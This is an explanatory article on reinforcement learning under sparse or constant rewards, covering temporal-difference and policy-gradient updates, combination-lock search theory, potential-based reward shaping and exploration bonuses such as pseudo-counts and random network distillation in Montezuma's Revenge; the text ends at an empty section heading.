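# Reinforcement learning with sparse or constant rewards: why uninformative rewards slow learning and destabilise representations

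## What a reward signal tells a learner, and when it tells nothing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. The program acts, receives a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards, without ever being shown the right decision. The method therefore depends on differences between rewards. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, and a constant reward is the same, or nearly the same, at every step, so both give the program little to compare. In the 1990s, theorists studied this difficulty by asking how long a blind search takes. The use of neural networks introduced a second problem, because a network that learns from such rewards can lose the ability to distinguish one situation from another.

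### A corridor with one reward

A small maze, used as a worked example in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), illustrates the basic terms. The maze is a vertical corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. The state is the learner's current situation, here the cell it occupies. In each cell, the learner can take one of two actions, up or down. A policy is a rule that assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the learner leaves by either exit.

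The learner's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of all the rewards still to come, and not just a high next reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value V(s) of a state s is the average return from that state under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return if the learner takes action a there and then follows the policy. With γ = 0.9 and the best policy, the action value of moving down is 1 in the bottom cell, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the top cell.

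The values rise steadily towards the exit only if the discount factor γ is strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the last step before the exit has any value, so the learner has no basis for choosing a direction in the upper two cells. At γ = 1 it has no basis for choosing in the middle cell, where up and down are both worth 1 because a learner that goes up can still turn round and collect the reward later.

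### Two ways to learn from a reward

A learner has to estimate these values from experience. Temporal-difference learning does it one move at a time. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner changes its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + η (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which compares the old estimate for s with a slightly better informed one, called the target, that combines the reward just received with the estimate for the next state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the learner can compute this target immediately, while methods that average whole returns must wait for the episode to end.

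The price is that news of a reward travels backwards slowly. Murphy follows a learner through the corridor with every estimate at zero to begin with, a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.9. The learner applies the same rule to action values, using the best next action in the target. Its estimates for moving down develop like this:

| After episode | Top cell | Middle cell | Bottom cell |
|---|---|---|---|
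| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first four moves of the first episode received no reward. Each gave an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the table did not change. Learning began with the fifth move, through the bottom exit, and the top cell's value took two more episodes to change.

Temporal-difference learning uses only the part of a reward that the current estimates failed to predict. If the reward is a constant c at every step of a task that never ends, the estimates settle at c/(1 − γ) in every state, which is 10 for c = 1 and γ = 0.9. From then on, every error is zero, and the learner cannot use the values to rank one state above another.

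Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ (the weights of a network, say), and after an episode the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, makes the update

θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode and Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the action just taken becomes more probable. The number in front of it decides how far to go and which way. If the return beat the baseline b(s), the action becomes more probable, and if it fell short, less.

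The baseline can be any function of the state that does not depend on the action. It leaves the expected update unchanged and affects only its variance, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows. The reason is short. The probabilities of all the actions in a state always sum to 1, so whatever some gain the others lose, and a number that multiplies all of them equally cancels out:

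Σₐ b(s) ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The value V(s) is a common baseline. The multiplier then estimates the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average.

Because of this cancellation, a constant return gives the learner no information about which action is better, and it can add noise. If two actions both lead to a return of 5, a baseline of 5 makes the multiplier zero and the policy doesn't change. With no baseline, the learner increases the probability of whichever action it samples. These changes cancel over many samples, but a short run of them moves the policy at random. If the returns are 5 and 6 instead, a baseline of 5.5 gives multipliers of −0.5 and +0.5. Returns of 105 and 106 with a baseline of 105.5 give the same multipliers.

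### Where the encoder gets its training

A table is enough for three cells, but no table is large enough when the state is a camera image or a game screen, so a neural network is used instead. The first part of the network, the encoder, turns the observation into a vector of numbers, called features. Later parts compute the policy and the value from that vector. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, write such a policy as π(a | φ(s)), where φ is the encoder. The policy depends on the state only through its features, so two states with the same features get the same action probabilities, however different they look.

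The encoder usually has no training signal of its own. In the common arrangement that Murphy describes, a single network outputs both the policy and the value, and a single loss trains all of its weights. Two of the loss's three terms, the squared temporal-difference error and the policy-gradient term, depend on the reward. The third favours policies that keep some randomness. It does not depend on the reward, but a network can satisfy it without telling any two states apart. Some researchers prefer separate networks for policy and value because they think the two need different features. Each network then has its own encoder, but the training signal still comes from the reward unless the designer adds another objective.

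The rewards therefore limit what an encoder can learn from its loss. In a network, the temporal-difference rule changes every weight in proportion to the error. While every reward is zero, the value function that fits the data is zero everywhere. A network can represent this function with identical features for every state, and the loss does not penalise it for doing so.

### Sparse, constant and uninformative rewards

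Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call rewards uninformative when the learner receives "sparse (mostly zero) or static (largely constant)" rewards throughout its trajectories. Murphy defines sparse reward as a reward function that is zero for almost all states and actions. Murphy's definition describes the task, whereas the first describes the rewards the learner collects on the paths it takes, which in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge are likely to be none. The first definition better predicts when learning will be difficult, because a learner can update only on what it encounters. In this sense, a reward is uninformative when it barely distinguishes the states and actions that the learner currently encounters.

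Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also put a number on it. Draw two states independently from those that the current policy π visits in the long run. Let rᵢ and rⱼ be the expected rewards in those states, averaged over the actions that π would take there. The reward dispersion is the average absolute difference between them:

E|rᵢ − rⱼ|

Suppose one in a thousand visited states gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Two independently drawn rewards differ only if exactly one of them is 1, which happens with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999. The dispersion is therefore 0.001998, or about 0.002. The maximum dispersion for rewards of 0 or 1 is 0.5, which occurs when half of the visited states give a reward of 1.

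In the reverse case, where 999 states in a thousand give a reward of 1 and one gives 0, the dispersion is again about 0.002, so a reward that is almost always present separates states no better than a very rare one.

Dispersion measures how well rewards separate states, so it is a good warning sign for encoders that learn from reward differences, but it is a weaker guide to whether the policy can improve. It depends on the scale of the rewards. Raising the reward in the rare state from 1 to 500 increases the dispersion to about 1, although the state is no easier to find. Dispersion also averages over actions. If every state offers two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, a beginner who picks between them at random has an expected reward of 0.5 in every state. The dispersion is then exactly zero, yet a learner could master each state in a handful of tries.

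### Frequent rewards with nothing to compare

Two standard test problems show that the frequency of a reward does little to determine how much a learner can learn from it. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right along a track to keep a pole upright. Under the rules in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, the learner receives +1 for every step, including the one on which the attempt fails. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart runs off the edge of the display or 500 steps have passed. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to climb out. It receives −1 at every step until it reaches a flag on the hill or until 200 steps have passed, the limit given on the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page.

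Both tasks give a reward at every step, so neither is sparse, but the constant +1 or −1 doesn't show which action was better. Within each task, the rewards have zero dispersion under any policy. The only information in the reward signal comes from when the episode ends. In CartPole with γ = 0.99, the return is about 9.6 for a state ten steps from a fall and about 63 for a state a hundred steps from one, so states can have different values even though every reward is the same.

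The Farama Foundation also documents an optional sparse version of CartPole, which gives a reward of 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the step that ends the episode. With k steps left before a fall, the return is (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) in the constant version and −γᵏ⁻¹ in the sparse one. Multiplying the second by γ, adding 1 and dividing by 1 − γ gives the first. Leaving aside the cut-off at 500 steps, all policies therefore rank in the same order under both versions, which makes them the same task.

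Mountain Car is harder than CartPole for an untrained learner, even though both tasks give a constant reward per step, because the learner's early actions affect when the episode ends only in CartPole. A random policy in CartPole drops the pole sooner on some attempts than on others, so the returns vary from the first few episodes. A random policy in Mountain Car that never reaches the flag gets −200 every time, whatever it does, and REINFORCE with a good baseline then multiplies its updates by zero. A learner with a table of values that all start at zero does somewhat better, because each −1 lowers the values of actions it has already tried. Once the car occasionally reaches the flag, some episodes return −150 or −120, and the −1 per step becomes a useful measure of speed.

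How informative a reward is thus depends on both the reward and the policy, and a reward can stop being informative when the policy performs very well as well as when it performs very badly. A CartPole policy that always lasts the full 500 steps gets a return of 500 every time, so its returns no longer show whether it balanced the pole steadily or got lucky.

A reward can also vary and still lead the learner away from the goal. The continuous-action version of Mountain Car subtracts 0.1 times the square of the engine force at each step and adds 100 when the car reaches the flag, according to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* page. Until the car first reaches the flag, the learner gets the most reward by leaving the engine off. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong ran several learners on this task, and all those without an intrinsic reward (a bonus that the learner computes for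 itself, in this case for reaching states it predicted badly) stayed at returns close to zero, which is roughly what they would get by leaving the engine off.

Uninformative rewards therefore leave a learner with two problems. It has to find the first useful reward with a policy that no reward has yet improved. Until then, its encoder also has to keep different states distinguishable, even though the loss that trains it does not penalise giving them the same features. In representation collapse, the features of different states become nearly identical. If this happens before the first useful reward arrives, the learner cannot associate that reward with the state that earned it.

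## How long random search takes to find a distant reward: theory since the 1990s

A learner that has never received a useful reward has no basis for preferring one action to another, so it starts by acting at random. The time it then takes to reach the first reward depends on both the distance and the layout of the environment. The layout, especially the effect of a wrong move, can increase the number of moves needed from a few hundred to a few million.

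### The lock and the line

The standard hard case is a combination lock. The learner has to make n correct moves in a row. In every position, one of two actions advances it by a step and the other returns it to the start, and only the last step earns a reward. Let Tₖ be the average number of random moves needed to get from the start to position k. To reach position k + 1, the learner first has to reach k and then make one more move. Half the time that move succeeds, and half the time the whole job begins again:

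Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + 1 + ½Tₖ₊₁, so Tₖ₊₁ = 2Tₖ + 2

Since T₀ = 0, the averages are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, which is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 for a lock of n steps. A 20-step lock takes 2,097,150 moves on average, and each further step roughly doubles that number.

Now suppose that a wrong move costs only one step, so that the learner wanders up and down a line. At the start it can only go forward. Let Dₖ be the average number of moves it takes to get from position k to k + 1. After a wrong move, the learner needs Dₖ₋₁ moves to get back to k and another Dₖ to get past it:

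Dₖ = 1 + ½(Dₖ₋₁ + Dₖ), so Dₖ = Dₖ₋₁ + 2

With D₀ = 1, these are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so the learner takes 400 moves on average to cover 20 steps. The lock and the line have the same number of states and a single reward at the same distance, so their rewards are equally sparse if sparsity is measured by counting rewarded states.

In *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, Koenig (1997) analysed a slightly easier lock, in which the start offers only the advancing action. Random play still needs about 1.6 million moves to reach a goal 20 steps away. Koenig also studied a line on which each position between the two ends has two actions that lead back and one that leads forward. A mistake moves the agent back only one position, but reaching a goal 20 steps away takes about 4.2 million moves because mistakes are twice as likely as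 progress.

Whitehead (1991) had already shown that the difficulty of random search depends on P, the share of moves that take the learner farther from the goal, among the random moves that change its distance to the goal. If P is exactly one half, search time grows linearly with the depth of the environment, meaning the greatest distance from which the goal can be reached. If P is larger, search time grows exponentially with depth, and the base is P/(1 − P). At P = 0.55 the base is 1.22, so ten more steps of depth multiply the time by about seven. Whitehead expected P to exceed one half in many interesting problems, such as a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at random.

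This difficulty did not show up in most test problems of the time. Koenig and Simmons (1996) pointed out that gridworlds and sliding-tile puzzles typically have as many actions leading into each state as out of it. In such environments, the number of moves that even a crude search method needs grows only polynomially with the number of states. Success on a grid was therefore poor evidence that a method could cope with a lock. However, Koenig admitted that he knew of no real-world task that resembled the lock or the backward-leaning line, and Whitehead's engine was an illustration rather than a measured result.

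### How a penalty makes tried actions look worse

Whitehead's result concerns Q-learning, the method that filled in the table for the three-cell corridor. With a learning rate of 1, its update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

If all the values start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the table stays at zero until the first success, as it did in the corridor, so the values don't record which actions the learner has tried. Until then, the learner breaks ties at random and so follows a random walk, which takes exponentially long to reach the goal in a lock. If it broke ties in a fixed order, it could loop forever.

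Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a small change in the rewards removes the exponential. The learner gets −1 for every move and nothing extra at the goal. In a three-step lock with γ = 1, and with every tie broken in favour of the wrong action, the search goes like this:

| Move | Position | Value of advancing | Value of returning | Choice | New value of the chosen action |
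|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | return | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | advance | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | return | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | return | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −2 | advance | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −2 | advance | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | return | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −2 | advance | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 9 | 1 | −1 | −2 | advance | −1 + 0 = −1 |
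| 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 | advance | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The learner opens the lock on its tenth move. On the first move it tries the wrong action, whose value drops to −1, so on the second it chooses the untried action. Later values also account for the moves still to come. On the third move, the value of "return" falls to −2 because the action takes one move and leads to a position already estimated to need at least one more.

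That second effect is essential. Koenig also examined a learner that only counts how often it has tried each action and picks the least-tried one. In the worst case, it needs exactly as many moves to open Koenig's lock as random play needs on average, because its counts don't reflect that "return" undoes all its progress.

For a three-step lock, the penalty saves little because random play averages only 14 moves, but the saving grows quickly with the lock's length. The values in the table can only fall, and no value can fall below minus the true number of moves to the goal by that route. The sum of all the values minus the best value in the current position falls by exactly 1 with every move from one position to another, so the learner can make only a limited number of moves before it reaches the goal. For the 20-step lock, the limit is 651 moves, including the moves at the start that lead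 nowhere, while random play averages 2.1 million.

For deterministic tasks in which the goal remains reachable from every state, the worst-case number of moves needed to reach it grows with the cube of the number of states. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, showed that no method that starts without knowledge of its surroundings has a better worst case over all such tasks. A learner that also builds a map and plans with it can still do much better in some of them. In one environment they built, Q-learning can need a cubic number of moves, while a version that builds a map needs only a quadratic number.

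The constant penalty carries no information about where the goal is, but it helps because it makes the initial values of 0 too optimistic. An action's value falls below 0 when the learner tries it, so untried actions look better. Optimistic initial values therefore work without any penalty. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) showed that changing either the rewards or the initial values is enough. With a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 and every value starting at 1, trying an action for the first time lowers its value to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is below the value of an untried action. Until it reaches the goal, this learner makes the same choices as the one with the penalty, provided that both break ties in the same way.

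The proof assumes that value estimates are stored in a table with a separate entry for each action. A neural network has no such separate entries, so adding a constant to its rewards has other effects as well. The proof also assumes that outcomes are deterministic. If they are random, a good action can fail on its first few tries, and its estimate can drop so low that a learner always choosing the best-looking action never tries it again. Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, proved that optimistic initial values combined with a small, constant learning rate make such errors unlikely at any given update.

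They also tested the idea on a chain with an easily reached reward of 1 at one end and a reward of 10 at the other, behind a lock-like series of steps. Learners with pessimistic initial values soon settled on the reward of 1 and took longer to find the better policy than a learner that acted purely at random. The advantage of optimistic learners over pessimistic ones grew exponentially with the length of the chain. On a simpler chain with only one reward, however, optimism was slower than starting from low random values, because the learner needed many updates to lower its inflated estimates. Optimism helps when there is a better reward to find, but the learner can't determine in advance whether there is one.

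### The wait after the first success

The learner has to find the reward repeatedly to learn the whole route, because one-step updates carry its value back by only one state per success, as in the three-cell corridor. In the 20-step lock with zero initial values, the first success teaches the learner what to do only in the final position. It then has to get through the other 19 steps at random, which takes about half as long as the first search, then 18 steps, which takes about a quarter as long, and so on. Together, these searches take about 4.2 million moves, twice as many as the first search alone.

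Longer updates reduce this delay. A multi-step return replaces the one-step target with several observed rewards followed by an estimate:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹rₜ₊ₘ₋₁ + γᵐV(sₜ₊ₘ)

With m = 5, value travels back five states per success, so a direct 20-step path needs four successes instead of 20. An eligibility trace also moves value back faster, but more smoothly. The learner keeps a score for every state, raises a state's score on each visit, and multiplies all the scores by γλ after each move, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. It then applies each temporal-difference error to all states in proportion to their scores. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a state 19 moves before the rewarded one immediately gets about 11 per cent of the final error. The drawback is that longer returns are noisier, because they include the luck of more moves and credit detours along with useful steps.

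Zhou, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Policy Convergence in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the time needed to find a reward from the time needed to spread its value. They trained Q-learning on square grids with the start and goal 40 moves apart, and at every step they returned the learner to the start with a small probability while keeping what it had learned. On a grid 120 cells wide, occasional resets helped a random walker find the goal sooner by ending long excursions into far corners. On a grid 60 cells wide, resets slowed the random walker, but a reset probability of 0.0015 still helped the learner settle on the shortest path sooner when it chose 10 or 50 per cent of its moves at random. This was because resets shortened the paths along which value had to spread. When 90 per cent of its moves were random, the learner behaved much like a random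 walker, and resets hindered its learning.

Resets also make the combination lock so hard, so their frequency matters. Zhou and colleagues tested resetting in a version of Mountain Car with a deeper valley on the left. They trained a Q-learning network with a reward of 1 at the flag and 0 elsewhere. Moderate resetting brought the car to the flag more often, but frequent resetting stopped it from building up the momentum to get there. When the reward was −1 per step, resetting made little difference. The researchers attribute this to the penalty, which gives a training signal on every move, so finding the flag is no longer the main obstacle.

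### Adding rewards without changing the goal

A designer who knows roughly where the goal lies can add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state, and for each move from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

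Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in z after N moves, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(z) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the learner's actions have no influence on it. The same holds for tasks that never end, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γᴺ then shrinks to nothing. The new action values are therefore

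Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. The same cancellation keeps a baseline from biasing a policy gradient.

In the 20-step lock with γ = 1, let the potential be k/20 in position k and 0 once the lock is open. Each correct move then earns 0.05, including the last, which earns 1 − 0.95. Returning to the start from position k earns −k/20. Opening the lock from the start still earns 1 in total, but the learner now receives it in 20 equal parts. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. With it, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner needs to look only one move ahead. A designer who could write down that potential would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng and colleagues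 gave methods for building one from the estimated distance to the goal or from the subgoals reached.

Bonuses that are not potential-based can change which policy is best. Suppose a learner on the 20-step line gets 0.1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the end. Walking straight to the goal returns about 2.65, but stepping back and forth between the same two cells forever returns 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5.03, so the learner does better by never reaching the goal. With a potential-based bonus, the learner would lose the bonus again on each step away from the goal. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to bonuses that lack this property. They also proved that only potential-based bonuses are safe in general, because any other bonus makes a worse policy look best in some environment.

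A constant potential also explains the step penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and Φ is 1 in every state except the goal, where it is 0. With shaping, ordinary moves earn γ − 1 and the final move earns 1 − 1 = 0. Dividing by 1 − γ turns these rewards into −1 per move and 0 on arrival. Zhou and colleagues compared the original goal reward with this step penalty in Mountain Car, so with a discount factor below 1, both of their reward schemes rank all policies in the same order. If resetting helped under only one of them, the likely reason is that network estimates starting near zero are optimistic under the step penalty but pessimistic under the goal reward.

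### Measures of how hard the search will be

Policy-gradient methods have a different difficulty with the lock because they don't keep a value for each failed try. Suppose the policy advances with probability p in every position. An attempt then opens an n-step lock with probability pⁿ, and the slope, which measures how much raising p would help, is npⁿ⁻¹. For 20 steps the slope is about 0.00004 at p = 0.5 and about 2.7 at p = 0.9. The gradient is therefore some 70,000 times weaker for a beginner than for a policy that is already good, and a slope that small might be mistaken for a sign that learning is complete. The learner also has to estimate the slope from its attempts, and at p = 0.5 only about one in a million succeeds. The same product of probabilities appears when a language model has to get many steps right to earn a reward.

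Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that policy gradients can converge to the best policy when a table stores the policy. That convergence can still take a very long time. Their analysis accounts for exploration through a condition number, which measures how far the states the learner trains on differ from those it needs to master.

A count of zero rewards does not capture this difficulty well. Arumugam and colleagues (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, observed that adding a positive constant to a sparse reward makes it non-zero everywhere and tells the learner nothing new. They proposed to measure how much a beginner's actions reveal about its returns. Let Z be the return. The quantity is

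I(A; Z | S) = E[KL(P(Z | s, a) ‖ P(Z | s))]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of returns changes once the action is known. A task is information-sparse if this average is tiny for every policy with which learning might begin. Treat each attempt at the 20-step lock as an episode that ends with the first wrong move. In the first position, the choice of action then carries about a millionth of a bit of information about the result. In the last position it carries a full bit, but a random player hardly ever gets there.

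Unlike reward dispersion, this measure doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. It also works when every state offers one action that pays 1 and another that pays 0, where a random player's dispersion is zero. If each choice is a separate episode, every action carries a full bit of information. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same idea to separate sparse rewards from delayed ones, which researchers often confuse. Rewards are sparse when nearly all actions leave the outcome unchanged, whereas with delayed rewards every action may affect the outcome, but the learner finds out late.

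Random exploration is exponentially hard in the worst case, yet many successful systems explore in no cleverer way. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property of the environment that would explain both outcomes. They considered a planner that tries every sequence of k actions and judges each by continuing with random actions m times. With A actions to choose from, each decision takes Aᵏ × m trials, which equals A raised to the power k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest value of this exponent for which the planner still finds the best action.

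In the 20-step lock, the effective horizon is about 20 however far ahead the planner looks. If it looks one move ahead, it needs about 2¹⁹ random continuations to find one success, and if it looks 20 moves ahead, it has to try all 2²⁰ sequences. On the line, random play reaches the goal sooner on average from a nearer cell, so a planner can look one move ahead and compare a moderate number of continuations. Random exploration is enough when random play already gives better results after good moves than after bad ones.

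Laidlaw and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for 155 deterministic environments and found that they closely tracked the performance of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to environments with random outcomes. The measure is limited as a forecast because calculating it exactly requires knowing which actions are best, which the learner of a new task has yet to discover.

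## Games in which random play never scores, 2013 to 2026

In 2013, DeepMind presented DQN, a neural network that learned to play games for the Atari 2600 console from the pixels on the screen. Atari games soon became a standard test for reinforcement learning. Most of them give points often, but a few hardly ever do. The best known of these is Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game from 1984. It comes close to the combination lock for which Koenig could name no real-world counterpart.

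### The first room

The player starts on a ledge near the top of an underground room. A key worth 100 points hangs near the left wall, and the route to it looks like this:

1. Climb down the ladder in the middle of the room.
2. Walk right and jump to a hanging rope.
3. Jump from the rope to the ledge on the right.
4. Climb down another ladder to the floor.
5. Walk left and jump over a rolling skull.
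6. Climb the ladder on the left and jump up to the key.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player scores nothing until they reach the key. If they fall too far or touch the skull, they lose a life and return to the start. After taking the key, they must go back to the top of the room and open one of two doors for another 300 points. Burda, Edwards and colleagues noted in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that rewards in this game are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

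DQN applies the Q-learning rule to a network instead of a table, and it explores with a method called epsilon-greedy. It takes a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. An Atari joystick with one button allows 18 actions, so at ε = 0.1, each action other than the highest-valued one has a probability of 0.1/18, or about 0.0056, at each decision. A specific sequence of five such actions has a probability of about 5 in a trillion. The true probability is higher, because several joystick positions often have the same effect, but reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge takes far more than five decisions. Until the first reward arrives, which action has the highest estimated value depends mostly on the network's random initial weights.

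In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, random play breaks a brick or two per game and scores points for each. Moving the paddle towards the ball therefore leads to slightly better results than moving it away, even if every later move is random. Laidlaw and colleagues found that random exploration is enough under this condition. DQN excelled at games of this kind, while most published agents averaged close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016).

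Random play does reach the key occasionally. According to Burda and colleagues, it finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million. The standard training run for DQN lasted 200 million frames, or about 50 million decisions, because the network chose an action only on every fourth frame. Random play for that long would find the key on the order of a hundred times. So part of the difficulty is that value spreads slowly after a first success, because the next success comes much later. Burda and colleagues concluded that the early failures were "not necessarily a failure of exploration". Later learners without special exploration methods reliably averaged about 2,500 points.

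### Counting visits to screens that never repeat

When an agent stores its value estimates in a table, setting them optimistically high at the start makes untried actions look attractive. This method works poorly with neural networks. Bellemare and colleagues tested a version of it on five hard Atari games, and it helped in only one, Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road.

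Another approach from the tabular theory is to count how often the learner has visited each state and to add a bonus that shrinks as the count N grows, usually in proportion to 1/√N. On an Atari screen, however, the exact arrangement of pixels hardly ever repeats, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues instead inferred a count from a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ its probability immediately afterwards. Suppose the model behaves as if it had seen this screen N̂ times among n̂ screens in total. Then

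ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For a model that simply counts, the formula returns the real count. A screen seen 4 times in 1,000 has ρ = 0.004 and ρ′ = 5/1,001, and N̂ comes out as 4. A model that generalises also gives a new screen some credit for similar screens, which is what a plain count can't do. The learner then receives an intrinsic reward, on top of the game's own, of

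0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01)

A new screen earns 0.5, and a screen with a pseudo-count of 100 earns about 0.005. The square root matters because earlier theory had shown that with a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N, the learner stops exploring too soon to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

To check the pseudo-counts, the researchers ran a fixed policy in Freeway that alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side of the road 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts for the two positions were much smaller than the real counts and in the wrong ratio, but they grew with the real counts and were lower for the rarer position. The correct order is enough to steer a learner towards rarer screens.

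In Montezuma's Revenge, a variant of DQN with this bonus learned to move through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, which is about 19 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The learner could not restore saved game states and used no knowledge specific to the game. Besides adding the bonus, Bellemare and colleagues mixed the one-step target with the whole return of the episode, which spreads value faster after a success. This improved results with and without the bonus.

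They also added the bonus to A3C, a policy-gradient learner, and trained it on 60 games. A3C failed to score at least 50 per cent better than random play on 15 of the games without the bonus, and on 10 with it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, a 2017 follow-up, looked at replacing the simple image model with a neural network. This is difficult because, as the paper points out, the theory needs a model whose rate of learning decays over time.

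### Prediction errors and the trouble with noise

A network usually makes larger errors on inputs unlike those it trained on, so its errors can measure novelty. The idea dates from the early 1990s. In its common form, a second network predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and the learner receives a bonus proportional to the error. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tried this with DQN on 14 Atari games, where DQN often learned faster than it did with epsilon-greedy exploration. In the puzzle game Q*bert, however, the bonus lowered the score. The game's appearance changed abruptly and the predictor couldn't adapt quickly, so the intrinsic reward was nearly constant across almost all states.

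Random outcomes cause a more persistent problem. Suppose the learner can flip a fair coin and must predict the result, coded as 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. A learner rewarded for errors can keep collecting this bonus indefinitely by flipping the coin and never going anywhere else. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent keeps watching a television that shows static.

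Random network distillation, or RND, avoids errors of this kind by changing what the network has to predict. Burda and colleagues took a network f with random weights and froze it. A second network f̂ trains on the observations the learner collects and tries to reproduce f's output. The bonus for observation x is the remaining error:

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The random network's output for a given observation never changes, so no error is unavoidable because of chance, and the predictor can in principle reduce its error to zero on observations it has seen often. The random network needs no information about the game, but it must give different outputs for different screens. The designers rescaled the observations carefully because the output of a frozen random network may otherwise hardly vary.

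They tested the principle on handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many images of zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was lower when it had trained on more images of that digit, as a measure of novelty should be.

A version of the noisy-television problem then appeared in Montezuma's Revenge. The RND experiments used sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action at random so that a learner can't succeed by memorising a sequence of inputs. They compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, keeping the rest of the system the same. The learner with the next-observation bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions make it impossible to predict whether one more step near the boundary will cross it, so the prediction error there never goes away. That learner averaged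 400 points, the value of one key and one door. RND averaged 8,152, above the human average of 4,753.

Random network distillation (RND) removes the error caused by unpredictable outcomes, but a screen of static that never shows the same picture twice still supplies new observations. The exploration bonus fades only if the predictor learns to generalise across static. Count-based bonuses have the same weakness, since every new pattern is a state with no visits.

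### What novelty alone could reach

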